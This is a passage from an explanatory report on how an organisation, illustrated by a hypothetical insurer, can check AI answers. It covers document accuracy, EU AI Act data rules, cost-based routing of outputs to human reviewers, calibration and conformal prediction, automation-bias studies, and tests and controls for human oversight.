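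Contradictions are easiest to find in exact details. Software can extract every deadline, limit and excess from the documents and list those that disagree. If the policy gives customers 30 days to report a flood and an old leaflet gives them 60, the assistant's answer may depend on which document the search returns. A language model can judge whether conditions written in ordinary prose conflict. Checking every pair of passages in a store of 10,000 would take about 50 million comparisons. Sorting the passages into 500 topics of 20 and comparing only within each topic reduces this to 95,000, but misses conflicts between topics.

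Neither test helps if every document contains the same mistake. Someone who knows the product still has to read the important pages, preferably whenever the terms change.

The insurer should also record which passages the assistant used for each answer. When a customer reports a false answer, staff can then trace it to its source and find other answers that used the same passage. If the passage was correct, the fault lies in the search or the model, and editing the document won't fix it.

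### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems built by training models on data to document where the data came from and how they labelled, cleaned and updated it. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also suit the place and setting of use. As an example of unsuitable data, Lamba and colleagues cite models that suggest ravioli and whiskey even when the request is in Arabic.

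The qualification "to the best extent possible" is necessary because nobody can verify every sentence in a large text collection. It also means that a wrong label doesn't by itself put the provider in breach, though a provider that had never looked for wrong labels would have a much weaker defence. Article 15 covers planted data and requires, where appropriate, measures against attempts to manipulate training data.

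Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data but doesn't mention documents that a system retrieves while in use, which probably count as input data. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls a high-risk system's input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither article expressly requires reference documents to be up to date, which would matter most for an assistant like the insurer's.

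### What a buyer can inspect

A deployer that buys a model can examine its own documents, any data it used for fine-tuning, and the model's answers to its own test questions. It usually can't examine the developer's training data. Even developers who let anyone download a model often keep that data private.

The AI Act gives buyers only partial information about training data. For high-risk systems, the instructions for use must include relevant information about the training data where appropriate. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind that probably underlies the insurer's assistant, must publish a summary of their training content. The insurer can learn from a summary what kinds of sources the provider used, but not whether they included a particular page about flood cover or whether that page was correct.

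The insurer has more leverage over a supplier of claims models, which are trained on smaller, more specific datasets. Before signing, it could ask who labelled the claims, what share a second person checked, and how many of those labels were wrong. A supplier that can't say who labelled the claims probably hasn't looked for label errors. The insurer could also run the model on a few hundred of its own past claims whose outcomes staff have verified.

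## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Accurate documents reduce false answers but don't eliminate them, so the insurer still has to decide which of its assistant's 10,000 daily answers a person should read before the customer does. Its detector flags 650 answers a day, of which 160 are false, and misses another 40 false ones.

### Ways to route outputs

The simplest rule is to review everything, which would take the insurer 1,000 hours a day at six minutes an answer. Reviewing only certain types of decision takes less time. For example, staff might read every answer about whether a policy covers a loss and none about office hours. An auditor can easily check that staff follow such a rule, but the rule doesn't distinguish doubtful refusals from obvious ones.

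Staff can instead review outputs for which the system reports low confidence, or that a separate detector flags, for instance because the policy documents don't support a claim. These rules catch different errors. For example, if an assistant answers with high confidence from an outdated page, only a check against the current policy would expose the mistake.

Reviewing a random sample turns up few errors, but it shows how many errors the other rules miss. Customers can also ask for a review, and they often know things the insurer doesn't, such as where the water came in. But they have no reason to ask if they believe a false answer.

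The best large test of routing is the Swedish MASAI trial in breast cancer screening. Software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every image, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. Among 105,915 women, the AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and required 44.2% less reading work, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), as HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, so these results can't be attributed to routing alone. At least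 one radiologist still read every image, so the trial provides no evidence for leaving outputs unread.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, *r* the cost of a review, and *k* the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Sending the output unread has an expected cost of *pL*. A review costs *r*, and the errors that the reviewer misses add *p*(1 − *k*)*L*. Reviewing is cheaper when:

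*r* + *p*(1 − *k*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves *r* < *pkL*, so the insurer should review when:

*p* > *r* ÷ (*k* × *L*)

Suppose a review costs 4 euros (six minutes at 40 euros an hour), reviewers catch 70% of errors, and an error costs 200 euros on average. Reviewing an output then saves money on average if its chance of containing an error is above 4 ÷ (0.7 × 200), or about 2.9%.

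| Answers reviewed each day | Chance of error | Cost of review | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 flagged | 25% | €2,600 | 112 | €22,400 | +€19,800 |
| 9,350 unflagged | 0.4% | €37,400 | 28 | €5,600 | −€31,800 |
| All 10,000 | 2% | €40,000 | 140 | €28,000 | −€12,000 |

The insurer should review only the flagged answers. On these figures, it would have no reason to review anything without a detector, because the average answer has only a 2% chance of being wrong. Even with the flagged answers reviewed, 88 false answers would still get through each day, 40 missed by the detector and 48 by the reviewers.

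The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much worse. But reviewing flagged answers would be worthwhile even if reviewers caught only about 8% of the errors.

The cost of an error matters more because it varies so widely. A customer given the wrong office hours wastes a trip, while a family given a wrong answer about flood cover might lose 20,000 euros. A loss that large lowers the threshold to about 0.03%, so staff should read every answer about flood cover, flagged or not. The insurer should therefore set a separate threshold for each type of decision and count the customer's loss as well as its own.

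The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of correct answers, the threshold would rise from 2.9% to about 4.2%.

### Confidence scores and calibration

For flagged answers, the insurer can use the group's average error rate. A confidence score could give each answer its own probability of being right, but only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of answers scored at 90% are right.

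Calibration alone isn't enough for routing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same score. The insurer's assistant could label every answer "98% confident" and match its overall accuracy, but nobody could use that number to find the 200 false answers.

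*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on sorting 1,000 IT support tickets after showing it some examples. The model reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%. Gupta then recalibrated the scores by replacing them with the accuracy measured on a separate set of tickets. Every score became 48%, which was close to the actual accuracy, but identical scores still couldn't be used to choose which tickets a person should review.

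Newer models vary a lot in how closely their stated probabilities match outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so a company that switched to this cheaper model and kept its old confidence threshold could let many more errors through.

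Better confidence scores also save reviewers' time. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems audit 750 patient cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. If a system decides a share *c* of cases alone and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewed cases end up right with probability *h*, the overall reliability is:

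*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To demonstrate a reliability of at least 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* was 90% and didn't measure it. Under that assumption, no system could exceed 90% overall, however many cases it sent for review.

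Comparing systems at a single target is imprecise, because a system that reports only a few confidence levels has only a few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and reached the target only by sending every case to a person.

### Letting a system abstain

A system abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best tradeoff between errors and rejected cases. If a system must be more confident before it decides alone, it makes errors at a lower rate, but its coverage, the share of cases it decides, also falls. Gupta's results for a simple classifier trained on past tickets show this tradeoff, with a cost of 5 units for a wrongly routed ticket and 1 unit for a ticket that a person routes.

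| Score needed to route automatically | Coverage | Accuracy on those tickets | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

Gupta assumes that people always route tickets correctly, so the cost rule gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 5, or a 20% chance of error. The classifier should then keep any ticket it has at least an 80% chance of routing correctly, but the lowest-cost cut-off in the table is 0.60.

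The reason is that the scores were poorly calibrated. The table implies that tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 went to the right queue about 85% of the time, and those between 0.50 and 0.60 about 73% of the time, so a score of 0.60 corresponded to a true accuracy of roughly 80%. An operator who treated the scores as true probabilities and set the cut-off at 0.80 would have paid 18% more per ticket. Choosing the cut-off from past cases with known outcomes, as Gupta did, is safer than relying on the scores alone.

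### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable confidence score into a list of possible answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Suppose the insurer wants a model to sort claims by cause of damage. The recipe in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, would work like this:

1. Staff establish the true cause of 1,000 past claims that the model didn't train on.
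2. For each claim, they subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A high result means the model was badly wrong.
3. To aim for a 90% hit rate, they sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 901st. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new claim, the system lists every cause with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

If the model assigns a probability of 55% to a burst pipe, 35% to a storm and 10% to theft, the list contains the burst pipe and the storm, so a person decides. If it assigns 85% to the burst pipe, the list has one entry and the system can file the claim itself.

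The list is guaranteed to contain the true cause at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model is. A bad model produces longer lists, so people have more to review.

But the guarantee holds only on average, so one-entry lists, which nobody reviews, may be wrong more than 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a case where the method meets the guarantee even though it is always wrong for one group, 10% of the population, and always right for everyone else. The insurer can fix this by running the procedure separately for each group, but only for groups it has thought of and has enough data on.

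The recipe above needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it doesn't suit an assistant that writes free text. Researchers have extended conformal prediction to generated text, and Dong and Shinnou (2026) offer a related method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The operator tries a series of cut-offs on past questions with known answers. For each cut-off, the operator calculates the error rate among the answers the system would send and adds a margin for chance, which grows with the number of cut-offs tried. Among the cut-offs that keep this total below a chosen limit, the operator picks the one that lets the system send the most answers. If no cut-off meets the limit, the method reports it as unattainable, so the operator can find this out before launch.

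Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new case is equally likely. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is hard to justify in practice because users adapt to earlier answers, and retrieved sources and models change.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on a multiple-choice benchmark with a 90% target. The hit rate was 90.2% when they calibrated and ran the models with the same settings, but averaged 63.9% when the numerical precision or the randomness setting differed. The drop was much smaller for some other combinations of model and dataset, so an operator can't rely on adding a standard safety margin. Since an outside provider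 may change such settings without notice, the insurer should recalibrate whenever its monitoring suggests a change.

### Systems that learn which cases to hand over

A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether a person would do better. A blurred X-ray may be as hard for a radiologist as for the AI, in which case handing it over takes time and gains little. In "learning to defer", a second model trains on cases with recorded answers from both the AI and people, and learns to predict whether the AI or a person will do better on a new case. The catch rate in the cost rule can then differ from case to case.

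*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a system that chooses for each case whether to use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI help. On 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help, the AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. The system reached 97.5% while sending 38% of cases to radiologists. The classic version, which can choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. The classic version beat both of its options on two larger datasets, but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers in those datasets.

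The 97.5% is impressive, but the dataset is small and the researchers pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists, so the system learned the strengths of an average radiologist rather than those of whoever is on duty. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and availability among the things its method doesn't cover. To do the same for its claims model, the insurer would need many claims with known true outcomes that the model and a handler had judged separately. Few insurers are likely to have such records for refused claims, so a threshold is a more practical place to start.

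### Staffing the review

At six minutes each, 650 reviews a day take 65 hours. If a reviewer can read for six and a half hours per shift, the insurer needs ten reviewers on duty each day. Because the assistant runs seven days a week and staff work five, the insurer needs to employ 14 reviewers, plus cover for holidays and sick leave.

If only five reviewers turn up, they should start with the answers where the chance of error times its cost is highest, rather than the oldest. Sending a flagged answer without review has an expected cost of about 50 euros, so it is usually better to tell the customer that an adviser will reply tomorrow. This works only for temporary shortages, because if the team is always too small, its queue will keep growing.

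Customers' requests for review belong in the same queue. At a threshold of 2.9%, a disputed answer is worth reviewing if more than about one dispute in 35 is justified.

### What a small audit can find

Unflagged answers don't pass the cost test, but the insurer knows their error rate only if someone samples them. Suppose staff check 300 at random, which takes 30 hours and costs 1,200 euros. The sample will contain 1.3 false answers on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

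(1 − 40 ÷ 9,350)³⁰⁰ ≈ 28%

That assumes the auditors recognise every false answer. If they caught only 70%, they would report a clean sample about 41% of the time.

Finding no false answers in a sample is weak evidence that they are rare. If 1% of unflagged answers were false, a sample of 300 would still contain no false answers about 5% of the time. After such a sample, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which would allow up to 94 false answers a day, more than twice the actual number.

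Checking 50 answers a day for 30 days takes five hours a day and gives a sample of 1,500. If staff found six false answers, the estimated error rate would be 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15% to 0.9%. That interval is still wide, and if the model or the documents changed during the month, the estimate would combine results from two different systems. But it would be precise enough to show that the error rate among unflagged answers is well below the 2.9% threshold.

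### When the law requires full review

A legal duty to review every output overrides the cost rule. For example, the Hong Kong securities regulator requires firms to fact-check high-risk output, so a firm can't skip checking such an answer because it has only a 0.4% chance of being wrong.

If the insurer's assistant came under such a duty, full review would cost 12,000 euros a day more than it saved. The insurer could pay for the review, restrict the assistant to topics the duty doesn't cover, or stop using it. If reviewers spread their existing 65 hours over all 10,000 answers, they would have 23 seconds for each and would probably miss most of the errors they now catch.

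A duty to review every output makes most sense when people outside the organisation suffer from its mistakes. A false face match may do little harm to the police but great harm to the person they arrest, so a rule that counts only the organisation's losses would lead to too few reviews. The duty makes less sense for minor, reversible errors, where reviewing everything takes reviewers away from doubtful cases.

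Other rules give individuals a right to human review. Where Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a claimant to human intervention, the insurer must provide it even if the model is almost certainly right. If staff review only the refusals where the model's confidence is below a threshold, the remaining refusals are solely automated decisions, and the insurer needs a permitted ground for each one.

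## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The insurer's plan to have people read 650 flagged answers a day assumes that they will correct 70% of the false ones. The insurer hasn't tested this, and reviewers in several experiments did much worse. Some also rejected correct advice.

### Catch rate and wrong-override rate

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or make a correct one wrong. The catch rate measures only the first kind of failure, so an organisation also has to measure the wrong-override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. It needs both figures because a reviewer who approves everything has a wrong-override rate of zero but catches no errors.

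Many experiments measure how often people depart from wrong advice. These figures tend to overstate the catch rate, because a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis in favour of another has overridden the AI without correcting the error.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *k* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-override rate. Review corrects a share *pk* of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − *p*)*w*, so it improves accuracy only when:

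*pk* > (1 − *p*)*w*

About 25% of the insurer's flagged answers are false. If reviewers caught 70% of those, they could wrongly change almost 23% of the correct ones before they did more harm than good. If they read all 10,000 answers, of which 2% are false, the limit would be 1.4% at the same catch rate. This limit falls as an AI system improves, because a smaller share of its answers are false.

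### When the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
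|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively a catch rate. More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The researchers chose the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the percentages may not apply in a real clinic.

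Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others.

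If the errors hurt the doctors' performance only in the three cases that contained them, the doctors got about 62% of those cases right. That probably overstates how well they resisted wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest received no wrong advice.

The way an AI system presents its answer also affects how often reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some alone and some with advice from GPT-4. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the model gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When both its first choice and its explanation were wrong, they gave that first choice as their own diagnosis 80% of the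 time. When the model gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, they adopted it about 31% of the time.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those working alone. But they still followed about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses, almost the same share as the group that saw little or no reasoning. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. The radiologists may have gained more from trusting correct advice than from catching errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites another study, of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations made no significant difference.

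When people review doubtful cases, as they do at the insurer, they may also adopt the AI's wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Help that exposed people to the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the help produced no statistically significant improvement, and people adopted the wrong answers more often than not. Reviewers of doubtful cases might therefore do better if they saw the evidence before the AI's answer.

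Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. A reviewer at the insurer would make a similar mistake by checking that an answer is polite and on topic without opening the policy.

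### When the AI is right

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these experiments, found that professionals gave the AI too little attention. The researchers, mainly based at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose a job or loan applicant from each of 12 pairs of these people, and paid the professionals according to how an applicant they chose had performed.

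A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which model they had. With either model, most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

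Despite this reluctance, the discriminatory model's advice shifted participants' choices against women and Italians. Participants were as likely to follow this model as the fair one. A biased system can affect outcomes even when reviewers ignore most of its recommendations, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many decisions. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

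Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports nearly the opposite behaviour. The difference may be because Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants to state their own preferences before they saw any advice, making them more willing to disagree. An employer can't assume that its reviewers will tend either to follow AI advice or to reject it.

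Overruling good advice can hurt people as much as accepting bad advice. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, cites research finding that far fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety, if US judges had followed the algorithmic recommendations they received about defendants.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

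The experiments predate today's models, so the averages are of historical interest, but the split is still relevant because it fits the inequality above, under which reviewers have more chances to do harm when the system is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, whom an organisation would most naturally choose as reviewers, tend most strongly to override algorithms.

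### What a lower catch rate would cost the insurer

How many of the day's 200 false answers reach customers depends on the reviewers as well as the detector.

| Catch rate | False answers corrected | Missed by reviewers | Missed by the detector | False answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 112 | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| 40% | 64 | 96 | 40 | 136 |

Two of the three groups in the mammogram experiment caught fewer than 40% of errors, so a 40% catch rate is not the worst case. The insurer's reviewers might do better, because they can often find the answer in the policy, whereas reading a mammogram requires judgement.

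Review would still be worth paying for if reviewers caught 40% of the errors, since it would avoid losses of 12,800 euros a day for 2,600 euros of reviewers' time. If the reviewers also replaced 10% of the 490 correct answers in the queue with false ones, they would add 49 errors and lose 9,800 euros. The insurer would then gain only 400 euros a day from the work of ten reviewers.

### Review that exists only on paper

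Some reviewers have no real chance to catch errors. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked the tests and treatments on each claim against a list that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. The decisions would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 30,000 hours at the six minutes per item that the invented insurer allows.

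Cigna said the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payments and did not use AI. The case is still a good example of nominal review, because a doctor approved each refusal, and a log of decision times would have shown how much review that approval involved.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, arguing that their health plans promised a medical decision by a doctor and that a batch signature does not meet that promise. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and found the others plausible enough to proceed. The ruling didn't settle how much attention a reviewer owes each case.

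Hurried review is also a problem without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court can rule for the creditor because the debtor hasn't responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. When the researchers audited 188 cases that creditors had won, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment altogether. A fair assessment of AI-assisted review would compare its failures with those of manual review like this.

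### The dispute over the human in the loop

Critics object to requiring human review without considering what it achieves. Wilson and colleagues call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They cite the legal scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that such policies lack evidence of any benefit and "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". An agency can use a system it couldn't otherwise justify, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues support oversight but make a similar criticism of badly designed oversight, which makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

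Financial officials raise a more practical objection, that there will soon be too much to review. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a person in the loop for everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic" and that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation report in the same month. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the report says that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and err at any of them, and that another AI agent may have to help monitor it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at both bodies consider overall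 accountability more important than keeping a person in the loop.

The FSB still includes human approval among the six oversight models in its report. In one case study, an AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and a bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year. It isn't known how much the analysts contributed to that drop, because the bank didn't run the agent without them. But the arrangement is sensible, because a few people can read every rule but not every card payment.

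Defenders of oversight accept much of the criticism and want better evidence. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written while the Act was still a proposal, argued that oversight can work and that the law should require tests of it. In an encouraging experiment, Worledge and colleagues gave law students an assistant that checked each legal requirement and linked its verdict to highlighted passages in the court file. Across 66 students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. This shows that AI can improve human review, but showing that human review improves the AI's results would also require a comparison with the assistant working alone.

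The critics seem right about untested human oversight, since the experiments give little reason to trust it by default. But catch rates varied widely with the design, so the experiments don't show that oversight is futile. Accountability is an incomplete substitute for oversight because a firm with a reason to find errors still needs a way to find them. For an answer about flood cover, that may well be a person checking it against the policy.

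### Ways to raise the catch rate

Planting errors is the most direct way to test reviewers, and it may also keep them alert. The insurer could add ten answers it knows are false to the queue each day, record what the reviewers do, and have software block those answers from reaching customers.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested simulated reviews of business briefs, warns that planted errors can overstate detection. Reviewers caught 89% of figures copied from another company, a conspicuous kind of error, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. The insurer should therefore plant false answers that customers or auditors have already found. It should also expect a lower catch rate in its audits of unflagged answers, where only 0.4% are false, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

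The same experiment suggests being careful about what reviewers are told about the system. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. These were simulations, so they are limited evidence about how people behave, but the insurer faces a similar risk. If a manager tells reviewers that the assistant is right 98% of the time, that is true across all answers but misleads reviewers about their own queue, where one answer in four is false.

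A warning about the particular case may help more than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The insurer could try something similar by showing reviewers which sentence its detector flagged, although they may then stop checking unflagged sentences.

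A cap on how many cases a person reviews in a shift is probably more useful than a minimum reading time for each case. A minimum time would prevent approvals in 1.2 seconds, but it can't ensure that the reviewer reads the case. Fast work also isn't always careless, as the law students with the assistant were both faster and more accurate.

Many systems have reviewers write a reason only when they disagree with the AI, which makes approval easier. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that advantage. Reviewers will soon default to writing "looks fine" in a free-text box, so the insurer should have them select the policy clause that supports or contradicts the answer. Prompts that only encourage thought have a weaker record. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in AI-assisted writing, including one about the AI's assumptions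 and one with "what if" questions, and found few significant differences in how often users missed errors.

Reviewers can also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions and could then change their answers after seeing those of AI systems. The AI systems misled them in only 1.7% of cases where their first answer was right, though this rose above 10% when two systems agreed on a wrong answer. Teams with a wrong answer often kept it if one of the systems agreed with them. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether answering before seeing it kept the 1.7% figure low.

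Judging first also takes time. If it added two minutes to each of the insurer's 650 reviews, the insurer would need at least three more reviewers a day. The insurer could reserve the method for refusals and questions about large losses.

None of this helps a reviewer who doesn't feel free to disagree. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The experiments above didn't vary reviewers' authority, so they can't show how much it matters. Still, the insurer can avoid obvious mistakes, such as requiring a manager's signature to reject the claims model's advice but not to accept it, or rating handlers by how often they agree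 with it.

### Testing whether oversight works

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it does not define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. The auditor can instead run an experiment in which the actual overseers work with the system for a set period, and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

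Experiments cost more than checklists and need people who know how to run them. Their results may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after a model update or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify its design afterwards as the best possible. An organisation can guard against this by writing down the catch rate it needs before it runs the test.

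The insurer could start with a fairly small test. Over a few weeks, it would mix 50 false answers and 200 correct ones into the normal queue, after experts had agreed on the verdict for each. If reviewers corrected 35 of the 50 false answers, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%, which would rule out a rate of 40%. If they changed 10 of the 200 correct answers to wrong ones, the wrong-override rate would be 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Fifty errors are too few to compare individual reviewers or types of mistake, so the insurer would have to keep planting errors to learn which reviewers need help and with which mistakes.

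A supervisor who watches a running system needs a different test, because there may be no single answer to correct. The insurer could introduce a fault into a copy of the claims model, such as a sudden doubling of refusals for one region, and time how long the supervisor takes to notice it and stop the system.

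## Overriding, stopping and undoing what a system does

A supervisor who notices that an insurer's claims model is suddenly refusing twice as many claims from one region might need to reject a single refusal, reverse refusals already sent, pause the model for that region, or stop it altogether. A system can have one of these controls without the others.

| Control | What it acts on | What the software needs |
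|---|---|---|
| Reject an output | One output that hasn't taken effect | A hold before the output takes effect, and a way to enter a replacement |
| Reverse a decision | One decision that has taken effect | The earlier state, and a record of what followed from the decision |
| Pause a function | One topic, region, document or tool | A separate switch for each, and somewhere for the paused work to go |
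| Stop the system | Everything | A switch outside the system, and a safe state |

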